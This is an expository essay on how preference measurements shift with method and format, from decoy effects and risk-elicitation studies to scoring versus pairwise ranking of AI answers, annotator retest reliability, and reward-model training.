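The decoy effect is less reliable than its fame suggests. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found that it often disappears when options are not described with numbers, and Yang and Lynn reported further failures the same year. Huber and colleagues replied that it reappears reliably if experimenters keep the main features of the original design. The decoy's position matters, for example, since an applicant who is worse than both A and B has little influence, and a poorly placed decoy can even reverse the effect. Numbers are not always necessary, since Slaughter and colleagues found a decoy effect in 1999 when people judged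 job candidates on video.

This suggests that decoys will usually be weak among text answers. Anyone can see that six years is more than five, but it is much harder to see that one message of condolence is better than another in every respect. If annotators can't tell that an answer is clearly inferior to one of the others, it has no obvious way to act as a decoy. Near-copies, such as two answers sampled from the same system, may be an exception. If one answer repeats another but leaves out a useful step, annotators can see at once which is better, and the fuller version may gain an advantage over an unrelated third answer.

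AI evaluators that stand in for annotators may have the same weakness. Valkanova and Yordanov found decoy effects when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job applicants, even after a warning about decoys. Those models are now old, and the experiment described applicants by exact years of experience or degrees, so it is poor evidence of how current evaluators judge prose.

A near-copy that is just as good as the original answer divides its support, as with "cat" and "feline", but a visibly worse copy may increase support for the original. If a developer collects choices from screens of four answers, an answer's popularity could therefore depend on which of its variants happened to appear beside it.

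## Several measures of the same person's taste for risk

Researchers have compared ways of measuring a preference most thoroughly for willingness to take risks. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) found that people's apparent taste for risk changed considerably with the method. Financial firms ask clients about this taste before selling them investments, and economists use it to explain choices about insurance and pensions. Both uses assume that a person's taste for risk stays fairly steady from one decision to the next. If it does, different methods should identify the same people as cautious.

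### How each method produces a number

The simplest method is a self-rating, in which a survey asks people to say, on a scale from 0 to 10, how willing they generally are to take risks.

Other methods infer the number from decisions about money. In a choice list, people work through a table of choices between two lotteries. In the version in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (Holzmeister and Stefan, 2021), the riskier lottery pays €19.25 or €0.50 and the safer one pays €10 or €8. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last, and people mark the row where they would switch to the riskier lottery. Someone who cares only about average winnings switches at 50%, and more cautious people switch later.

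A quicker method is to have people choose once from six coin tosses. One pays €9 whichever way the coin lands, another pays €6 or €15, and the riskiest pays nothing or €24. The tosses with a wider spread mostly pay more on average, so a cautious person accepts a lower average payoff for safety.

To compare a row in a table with a choice of coin toss, economists assume a formula for how much people value a sum of money *x*:

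$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\varphi}}{1-\varphi}$$

A person with a φ of zero cares only about average winnings, and a higher φ means more aversion to risk. Each answer narrows φ to a range. Switching at 70% in the choice list implies a φ between about 0.41 and 0.68, and picking the toss for €6 or €15 implies one between about 0.6 and 1, so a person with a φ of 0.62 should do both.

### Four methods in one sitting

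Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students in Innsbruck both of these money tasks and two more, in random order, and paid each student for one task drawn at random. In one of the extra tasks, students chose between a coin toss for €5 or €15 and each of nine guaranteed amounts. In the other, a computer collected one of 100 boxes each second until the student stopped it. Each box was worth 50 cents, but one contained a bomb that would wipe out the earnings if collected, and students learned where it was only at the end.

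| Method | What someone with φ = 0.62 would do | Estimated φ for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Choice list | Switch at 70% | 0.60 |
| Single pick | Take the toss for €6 or €15 | 0.39 |
| Toss or certain sum | Accept €10 but refuse €8.75 | 0.84 |
| Boxes | Stop after about 28 boxes | 0.63 |

All four estimates are above zero and 72% of the students were risk averse in every task, so caution in general carried over. But the degree of caution differed between tasks. Someone with a φ of 0.84 would pick the toss for €6 or €15, yet the estimate from the task where students picked a single toss was 0.39, which fits the toss for €3 or €21.

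Individual differences carried over weakly. The rank correlations between tasks ran from 0.22 to 0.37, so a student's rank in one task accounted for only 5% to 14% of the variation in ranks in another. Holzmeister and Stefan also counted how often the φ ranges from a student's answers overlapped. Of the six possible pairs among the four tasks, an average of 2.8 overlapped, compared with 1.3 for simulated students who picked at random. But the overlaps looked much the same when the researchers built artificial students by drawing each answer separately from the real students' answers, so one person's four answers were about as consistent with each other as answers from four different people. This measure is coarse, because the ranges are wide and most students were moderately cautious. The correlations, though low, show that something about the individual did carry over.

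The students seem to have known that they were taking different amounts of risk. After each decision they rated its riskiness from 1 to 7, and on average they gave higher ratings in the tasks where they had behaved less cautiously. Students who were better with numbers, or understood the tasks better, were no more consistent. Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that the differences were deliberate, because someone with one stable taste for risk would have rated all four decisions about equally risky.

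The ratings make carelessness an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that the students had a different preference in each task. The person with a φ of 0.62, who is perfectly consistent, could sensibly call the boxes riskier, because that person has a 28% chance of earning nothing from the boxes and gets at least €6 from the coin toss.

### Two assumptions that stand or fall together

Suppose a student picks the toss for €3 or €21, which implies a φ below about 0.42, but doesn't switch in the choice list until 80%, which implies a φ of at least 0.68. Her taste for risk may have changed between the tasks. The tasks may instead bring out different preferences, in which case procedure invariance fails. Or both tasks may measure the same stable preference, and she may have made a mistake.

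Holzmeister and Stefan argue that nobody can test preference stability and procedure invariance separately. When a person's measured taste for risk differs between two tasks, a researcher who concludes that the taste changed has assumed that both tasks measure the same thing, while one who concludes that the tasks measure different things has assumed that the taste stayed the same. Even calling the person inconsistent requires both assumptions. The same ambiguity arises when an annotator scores one answer higher but chooses the other.

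Repeating each task after a few months helps because the procedure stays the same. If the student gave the same two conflicting answers again, a passing change in taste would be a poor explanation for the conflict. If her answers changed, the researcher still couldn't tell whether her taste had changed or she had made a mistake.

### Self-descriptions agree with each other but not with behaviour

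*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger study that did repeat its measures. In it, 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spent a day completing 39 measures of risk taking. Twenty-two were self-descriptions, including ratings of how willing people were to take risks with their money or health. Eight were reports of actual risky activities, such as smoking, drug use and gambling. Nine came from behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a virtual balloon.

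On average, the self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.20 with each other, the behavioural measures had a correlation of 0.08 with each other, and the correlation between the two types was 0.06. When the researchers ranked everyone on each behavioural measure and averaged each person's ranks, the result was almost what random ranking would produce.

Frey and colleagues then looked for a general factor of risk preference, which they called R. The idea comes from intelligence research, where people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and one number per person can summarize much of that pattern. They found such a factor, and it accounted for a substantial part of the variation in many of the self-descriptions and reports of risky activities, but little or none in the behavioural measures. R and seven more specific factors together explained 31% of the variation in all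 the measures, and R accounted for about three fifths of that. A stricter version of the analysis kept only 13 measures, none of them behavioural.

R was also very stable. When 109 of the participants repeated everything six months later, their two scores on R correlated at 0.85. The average correlation was 0.68 for individual self-descriptions, 0.65 for reports of risky activities and 0.46 for behavioural measures. Averaging many measures removes some noise, which probably made R more stable, but combining the lottery tasks into their own factor did little to make them more stable.

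R might simply reflect a consistent self-image, since even the figures for smoking and gambling are self-reported. Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with the judgements of people who knew the participant, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. That is decent evidence against pure self-deception, although impulsivity is a different trait. Frey and colleagues suggest that self-descriptions are stable because people draw on the same remembered episodes each time, whereas in each behavioural task they construct a preference from that task's cues. If so, whether a preference is stable or constructed afresh can depend on how it is measured.

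The pattern also holds outside Basel and Berlin. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 57 samples from long-running surveys, with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. They used repeated answers to estimate reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error.

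| Type of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with measures of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Report of risky activities | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural task | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Correlations between measures of different types were around 0.1 or lower. The results behind the averages differed widely by topic, especially for reported activities, where reliability was 0.91 for smoking but 0.18 for unethical behaviour.

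### No single preference, or too much noise to see one

A behavioural task with a reliability of 0.25 is unlikely to correlate strongly with any other measure. Each person may have a single taste for risk that the tasks are too noisy to show. Researchers can correct for this noise by dividing the correlation between two measures by the geometric mean of their reliabilities. The result estimates how strongly the measures would correlate without random error.

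The correction raises the correlations between self-descriptions and behaviour, but they remain low. It raises a correlation of 0.06 to about 0.11 using the averages from Frey and colleagues, and a correlation of 0.1 to about 0.26 using the reliabilities from the meta-analysis. Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Whether the two measures were of the same type, and whether they concerned the same area of life, explained much more.

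Noise may explain far more of the disagreement between behavioural tasks. The same correction raises the meta-analysis's average for pairs of behavioural tasks from 0.20 to 0.80, but it raises the 0.08 from Basel and Berlin only to about 0.17. One likely reason is that the surveys mostly used questions about investments, gambles and insurance, while Frey and colleagues used a wider mix of tasks. Corrections this large are also fragile, and Frey and colleagues warn against relying on them when reliability is low.

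Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, avoided large corrections for random error by asking everything twice within one survey. In a representative sample of 1,950 Americans, random error made up 18% of the variation in self-rated risk tolerance and 25% of the variation in how much people valued a lottery with real payoffs. With so little error, two measures of the same thing would correlate at nearly 0.8 before any correction. The correlation between the self-rating and the lottery valuation was only 0.13 after correction. The self-rating correlated more strongly, at 0.19, with how much money people gave to another participant.

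This is the strongest evidence that noise isn't the only explanation, but it addresses only noise that differs between the two times people were asked. Chapman and colleagues found that many people answered self-ratings with 0, 5 or 10, especially those who scored low on a test of cognitive ability. Someone who picks 5 both times because it is in the middle looks perfectly reliable. Summarizing their own comparison of three methods, the economists Loomes and Pogrebna similarly warn that in money tasks, people who are unsure what they want may adopt a rule of thumb that settles every question in one procedure but doesn't help in another. An annotator who always prefers the answer with more headings would also be very consistent, and a developer could mistake that for a firm preference.

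Noise can also shift averages. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) models choices and valuations as having different amounts of noise, and shows that people with stable preferences can still favour the safe option more often in one format than in the other. Suppose a safe bet is worth €1 more to someone than a risky one. If the error in comparing the two has a standard deviation of €0.80 when she chooses and €4 when she sets prices, she will choose the safe bet 89% of the time but price it higher only 60% of the time. Symmetrical errors like these move the percentages towards 50% but not past it, so they can't explain why most people in the gamble-pricing experiments asked more for the long shot while about half chose the safe bet.

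Goossens measured pension fund participants' taste for risk with three methods. He could reproduce how closely the results agreed by allowing each method its own level of error. He suggests that some participants were confused, did not understand a task, or did not know their own preferences in it. Clearer instructions could help people who are confused but not people who have no preference to report, and the error term does not distinguish between them.

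The two readings therefore conflict less than they first appear to. It is quite plausible that similar money tasks measure a shared preference hidden by noise. The evidence favours the view that self-descriptions reflect different preferences from those tasks, or at least a different mixture of preference, memory and habits of answering.

Correlations between individuals matter most to a developer fitting a model to each user. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled judgements depends more on averages, but averages did not always carry over between measures either. Chapman and colleagues ranked 43 US states by their residents' average risk tolerance, once from self-ratings and once from choices about money, and found no significant relationship between the rankings. Some state averages are based on only a few dozen people, so the rankings are rough, but the same mismatch appeared across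 much larger regions. People in the Upper Midwest, for example, rated themselves as highly cautious but made relatively bold choices with money.

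## Scoring AI answers one at a time and ranking them in pairs

Annotators usually see two AI answers side by side, while users usually read one. This difference can reverse a preference even when people answer on the same scale both times. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each, while others saw and priced only one. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, gives the average prices:

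| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |

Every student named a price, so a difference in response scale can't explain this reversal. The $4 gap between the dictionaries when students saw each one alone could be due to chance, but the change between conditions is much too large to be.

### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

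Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. A student who sees one dictionary therefore relies mostly on the cover. A student who sees both notices that one has twice as many entries, and cares more about that than about the tear. Hsee uses the term "evaluability" for how easy a quality is to judge on its own.

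If this is right, giving people the missing background knowledge should remove the reversal. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes Hsee's test of this with 202 students and two CD players, one with less distortion and the other with room for more discs. Students who saw only one player offered more for the larger one ($256 against $212), but those who saw both offered more for the better-sounding one ($228 against $204). Other students were also told the range of distortion figures for most players on the market. They offered more for the better-sounding player whether they saw one player ($222 against $177) or both ($222 against $186).

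None of these experiments involved text, but AI answers also have qualities that are hard to judge in a single answer. Someone who reads one answer about a medicine may not notice that it leaves out a warning about alcohol, but an annotator will notice if the other answer in the pair includes the warning. Spelling mistakes, a rude tone and a refusal to help are obvious either way. So pairwise comparisons may give completeness more weight than it has for a user who sees only one answer.

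Extra length could have a similar effect. Hsee (1998) compared a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware with a larger set that added seven intact pieces and a few broken ones. When each person saw only one set, people judged the smaller set more favourably. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. A long AI answer may likewise contain everything in a shorter one, plus some useful additions and a few weak paragraphs. Annotators who compare the two could prefer the long answer for its additions, while a user who sees only that answer mostly notices the weak paragraphs. This is one way annotators could sincerely prefer answers that users find too long.

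People may make the same mistake when choosing for themselves. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often compare several options when they choose but then experience only the one they chose, which can lead them to pick an option they enjoy less.

The contrast between annotators and users is a matter of degree. Hsee and Loewenstein's review treats joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a continuum, because someone who judges options one after another may remember the earlier ones. An annotator who has scored 200 answers can compare the next one with those, and a user who asks two chatbots the same question is also comparing answers.

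### A direct test with AI answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was the first systematic comparison of scores and rankings for AI answers. It used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen annotators scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the answers in each pair, picking the better one or calling them equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of those judgements. They checked whether the answer with the higher score had also won the comparison.

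| | Ranked equal | Ranked A higher | Ranked B higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Scored A higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Scored B higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | |

The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie, so most of the disagreements that Bansal and colleagues emphasize were not outright contradictions. Ties are common with scores because the scale is coarse. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and an annotator who thinks two answers both deserve a 6 can't record a slight preference for one of them.

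Both formats produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs. The winners differed in 14.2% of all pairs, or about 34% of the pairs where both formats produced one. Random choices would differ 50% of the time, so the scores did predict the rankings, but not well.

Some of this disagreement would have occurred without any change of format, because annotators also disagree with each other. Bansal and colleagues found that one annotator's rankings agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, scores and rankings agreed 63.1% of the time (40.6 plus half of 45), so by this measure switching formats caused no more disagreement than switching annotators.

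The format may still have an effect. The comparison between formats combined three judgements on each side, which should cancel out some individual error, so two groups of three using the same format would probably have agreed more than 62.7% of the time. The researchers had only four judgements per item, too few to form two such groups, so it's unknown how much of the disagreement the format caused.

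Some evidence suggests that close calls contributed to the disagreement between the two formats. The two answers' scores differed by an average of 1.58 points when both formats produced the same winner, and 1.28 points when they produced opposite winners.

In some cases, though, annotators in the two groups seem to have valued different things. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with strict rules about its length and wording. Two of the three annotators who compared the answers preferred the second, and one explained that it turned the task into a riddle while the first was "kind of boring". The annotators who scored the answers separately gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, mostly because the second broke more rules. Bansal and colleagues also mention a case where people gave a denser answer the higher score but preferred the more accurate one in a direct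 comparison. These examples show no consistent difference that a developer could correct for.

In another test, annotators saw both answers together and scored each from 1 to 7. The order of these scores disagreed with that of the separate scores in 58% of 500 comparisons, about as often as the rankings had. Both sets of scores used the same scale, so the scale can't explain the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people focus on different qualities when they see two answers, which would fit Hsee's theory. But a second round of separate scores might also have disagreed with the first quite often, and the researchers don't report one.

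### Do the differences survive training?

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on rankings and another on scores. They had too few human judgements for this, so they used GPT-3.5's judgements for both. GPT-3.5's rankings and scores also conflicted. Of the pairs with a winner in both formats, 38% had a different winner in each.

The researchers generated 64 answers with Alpaca for each of 553 new prompts and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring one. People then judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model, by either ranking or scoring them. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of a randomly selected Alpaca answer.

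| | Judged by rankings | Judged by scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on rankings | +11.2 | +4.3 |
| Reward model trained on scores | +5.3 | +5.0 |

Both reward models improved the answers under both formats, so part of what they had learned transferred. The human results support only half of Bansal and colleagues' stronger conclusion, that each format of judging favours the reward model trained on the same format. When people used scores, the score-trained model led by 0.7 points, or about four of the 553 prompts. A win rate based on 553 prompts has a margin of error of up to about four points either way, so this lead could easily be chance. When people used rankings, the ranking-trained model led by 5.9 points, which is more credible, though not overwhelming.

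The safer conclusion is that training on rankings had a clear advantage when people judged by rankings, and that this advantage disappeared when they judged by scores. Ties may explain part of the loss. They count as half a win for each side, which pulls win rates towards 50%, and scores usually produce more ties than rankings do. A developer choosing between these two reward models would still have good reason to pick the ranking-trained one, because it did much better when people judged by rankings and about as well when they judged by scores.

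The pattern that Bansal and colleagues describe was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the judge. In a version with a different type of reward model, the ranking-trained model won 47.3% of the time under rankings, compared with 43.9% for the score-trained model. Under scores, the ranking-trained model won 42.0% of the time and the score-trained model 47.7%. To check whether the different training formulas caused this, the researchers converted the scores into pairwise preferences and trained on both datasets in the same way. The model trained on the score data still did better under scores (46% against 42%) and worse under rankings (45% against 47.3%).

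That rules out the training formula as the whole explanation. But GPT-3.5 supplied both the training labels and the final judgements in these tests, so they show that its habits in each format carried over to its later judgements. The experiment with human judges tests whether reward models trained on an AI system's judgements match what people prefer. Neither kind of test shows how well human preferences learned in one format predict human preferences in the other.

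### Both formats in the same sitting

A later dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), contains human judgements in both formats. Annotators looked at two answers, scored each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, and then said which was better and by how much. The difference between the two helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference.

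Three features of the study may explain why this correlation is so much higher than the agreement that Bansal and colleagues found. Annotators could see both answers when they scored them, so both formats were joint evaluations in Hsee's sense. They also chose just after scoring, and most people would avoid contradicting themselves so soon. Finally, Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between group averages, after discarding outlying judgements. The correlation is good evidence that changing the response scale need not change the preference much, as with the attractiveness ratings of delayed payments, but we can infer little from it about whether people would give the same scores to answers they saw alone.

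Even here, the two formats did not give the same information. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that comparisons reveal finer distinctions than a five-point scale can. That is plausible, but annotators could not declare a tie, and their guidelines told them to prefer the shorter answer if two were otherwise equal. Some of these apparent preferences may come from that rule.

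Wang and colleagues used the data to train several versions of a reward model from the same language model. They tested each version on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each contain a better and a worse answer. Each result is roughly the percentage of tasks in which the reward model scored the better answer higher.

| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Scores | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
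| Preferences with their strength | 92.7 |
| Scores, then preferences with their strength | 93.7 |
| Scores, then the same scores converted to pairs | 92.9 |
| Preferences with their strength, then scores | 92.2 |

Training on scores and training on preferences with their strength gave results only 0.3 points apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the model uses the strength of each preference. Training on scores first and then on preferences gave the best result. Replacing those preferences with converted scores removed the gain, which suggests that the comparisons added information the scores lacked.

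These differences are too small to be conclusive. With 2,985 tasks, each result has a standard error of about half a point or more from chance alone. Wang and colleagues also saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one that did best on RewardBench, which makes small leads even less reliable. The evidence that both formats are about equally good for this purpose is stronger than the evidence that combining them is better.

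RewardBench also tests only whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, so it can't show whether the model's scores match the opinion of someone who reads one answer on its own.

Another of their experiments gives a hint about this. They trained chatbots either directly on preferences or on scores converted to preferences, and had versions of GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. On two tests where the judge compared each answer with a reference answer, the chatbot trained on real preferences did clearly better, by 40.4% to 32.6% on one and 52.8% to 47.7% on the other. On a third test, where the judge scored answers from 1 to 10, the chatbots were almost level at 8.66 and 8.61. Bansal and colleagues had likewise found that data from comparisons has an advantage mainly when answers are judged by comparison. But the three tests used different prompts, and the judge was an AI model,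 so the results may not differ because of whether the judge compared or scored the answers.

The two kinds of reward model also score answers on different scales. The score-trained model's outputs usually stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means a perfectly helpful answer. The best preference-trained model's outputs ranged from about −33 to 3, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. A developer who wants to discard every answer below a certain quality needs scores that correspond to fixed levels of quality, which comparisons alone don't provide.

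### Experts who scored and compared the same paintings

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same people use both formats, though they judged paintings rather than AI answers. The participants were fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting, five for each of three genres. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, then compared the same paintings in pairs after a two-day rest.

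The experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings in pairs than when they scored them one at a time. Their agreement was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with scores, on a measure that runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. One reason is that they used the scoring scale very differently. Experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s each gave ranged from 10% to 81%, even though everyone could consult reference paintings for each level. An expert who gives mostly 1s and 5s leaves many paintings tied, so those scores produce only a crude ranking.

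The comparisons also took about 108 hours in total, against 7 for the scores, and more judgements would make the rankings steadier in any format. But the experts still agreed more often on individual pairs when they compared them directly. All five gave the same verdict on 42.4% of pairs, against 28.7% when Zhao and colleagues inferred the verdicts from scores. The experts always did the comparisons second, when they already knew the paintings, which may also have helped.

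Higher agreement makes comparisons better for predicting other comparisons, but it doesn't show that they are closer to what someone thinks of a painting seen alone. Seeing two paintings together may lead all the experts to focus on the same prominent feature, which would increase agreement even if that feature matters less to them when they see only one.

Zhao and colleagues combined the formats by taking the order from the comparisons and the level from the scores. They first estimated a quality *q* for each painting from the comparisons. Then they selected a few paintings whose scores the experts agreed on, and used them to convert *q* into a score from 1 to 5:

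$$\hat{s} = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(aq+b)}}$$

The constants *a* and *b* are chosen so that the selected paintings stay close to their average scores. Two methods of estimating *q*, one a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties, gave almost identical results. But both methods used the same comparisons and selected paintings, so their agreement is not evidence of transfer. The level also remains a convention among these experts, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

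They also trained an AI model to score paintings, using scores derived from an AI model's pairwise judgements. The trained model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the combined expert scores and 0.62 with the plain average of the experts' original scores. A model trained on comparisons may be better at predicting scores whose order also comes from comparisons. But the original scores are noisier, which alone would lower the second correlation.

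The agreement figures compare the experts with each other, so they don't show how often an expert's scores predicted that expert's own choices. Zhao and colleagues plan to release every individual judgement, which will let other researchers calculate this. They could then compare the result with how often the experts gave the same verdict when they saw a pair again, which was between 78% and 93% of the time.

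## Repeating or rewording the question put to annotators

The painting experts' 78% to 93% is their test-retest agreement, or how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again in the same format. Without this figure, we can't tell how much of the disagreement between scores and choices comes from the format, which was the problem with the comparison by Bansal and colleagues. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that researchers can't calculate it from most preference datasets, because the same person rarely judges the same answer twice.

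### Asking again three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of people's judgments of AI answers. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Both answers came from the same AI system, but only one was written with access to facts about the person's life. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 pairs, or 68%.

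People who had called an answer "much better" favoured it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". Slight preferences may be less stable, but with so few cases the gap could be due to chance. The overall figure is still striking, because the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially, and people were judging answers to their own questions, which makes lack of interest in the topic a poor explanation for the changes.

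The researchers then trained a reward model on the strong preferences and found that it predicted 72.8% of them, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% retest rate. But the retest rate is not necessarily the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability *m* each time. Ignoring ties, they agree with themselves with probability

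$$m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

If *m* is the same for every pair, 73.9% agreement implies an *m* of about 0.85, and a model that always predicted the usual favourite would be right 85% of the time. If people are instead certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the same agreement implies that the highest accuracy a model could reach is 74%. The model may therefore be close to the highest possible accuracy or 12 points below it, and two answers per pair from ten people aren't enough to tell which.

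Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators who work under the same stressful conditions may all shift in the same direction, which collecting more judgements would not average out. They propose a way to test this but report no data. A retest also can't detect an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "supportive".

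### Searching existing datasets for repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for people who had judged the same thing, or nearly the same thing, twice. In PRISM, participants scored AI systems' answers from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts and counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

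Both rates probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs contained identical answers. The answers in the other 71 differed at least slightly, so some may have deserved different scores. An appendix gives a rate of 55% for a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, but the rate is nearly the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones. That suggests many of these pairs were different answers to the same prompt, which participants had good reason to score differently.

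The PluriHarms figure has a clearer problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and Li and colleagues judged that four of those pairs deserved different ratings. In one, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, while the second asks what personal details it holds about its pupils. An annotator who rated the second prompt as clearly more harmful did what the researchers expected, but was still counted as inconsistent. Their breakdown shows that this accounts for 106 of the 240 inconsistencies. The differences between paired prompts are partly deliberate, because the researchers had an AI system write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to harmful, and allowed up to two of them into the final set.

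### Four explanations for a changed score

The strictest test in PRISM used cases where the prompt, the answer and the AI system were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such cases with a difference of at least 15 points and sorted them into four categories. One category, the non-attitude, comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. He concluded that they had answered without having an opinion.

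| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no opinion to report | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference: several reasonable ways to judge | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact: misreading or confusion | 4 | A reply that only repeated the question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

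The categories describe plausible ways for a score to change, but the counts can't show how common each one is, because the researchers selected these cases for their differing scores and don't report how many exact repeats received stable scores. They also assigned the categories partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk were classified as non-attitudes, which the researchers take as support for their scheme, but their coding rules made that result likely. They acknowledge that the sorting involves interpretation, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

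Some of the 44 may involve identical answers scored at the same time rather than on separate occasions. The data format in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) shows that after the opening message, participants scored answers from one AI system in the same turn, with one answer marked as chosen. If the system produced the same text twice, a participant would have scored two copies together. This would explain why one of the repeated prompts is "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled", which few people would type in two separate conversations. Someone who has to choose between two copies may score them differently just to separate them, so different scores in these cases aren't evidence that the person's view changed between occasions.

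### Rewording a request

For the remaining three PluriHarms pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts made the same request in different words.

| Subject of the request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Scores over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
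| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

One person rated the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues treat such cases as constructed preferences, in which annotators reacted to surface wording. Inattention could also explain them, but the researchers reply that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. The table gives some support to this, because the easy question about executives produced large differences less often than the technical ones, and carelessness alone should have produced them about equally often. But technical prompts are also easier to misunderstand, so some of those differences may reflect misunderstanding rather than preferences.

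A more basic difficulty is that nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. If someone would rate an identical prompt 80 today and 45 tomorrow, that inconsistency would look like an effect of wording in this analysis. To measure the effect of wording, researchers would need to repeat some prompts word for word and see how much more the scores change when they reword the prompts.

For a reward model trained on everyone's ratings, the averages matter more than individual scores, and they hardly changed in two of the three pairs. The averages for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points. The wording may have had a real effect, or the prompts may not be equivalent. In the first, the user asks how to increase the reaction rapidly while ignoring alarms. In the second, the user asks how to maximize power output, which may sound more like a legitimate engineering goal. A single researcher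 decided which pairs were equivalent.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The best-known result from Ghafouri and colleagues is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child safety, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme:

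$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected if prompts were grouped at random}}$$

An annotator who rates every privacy prompt 20 and every child safety prompt 80 gets a perfect consistency score of zero. Separating mild requests from serious ones within each theme makes an annotator look less consistent, although it is arguably better judgement. This is a serious weakness when the dataset is designed to include prompts at every level of harm.

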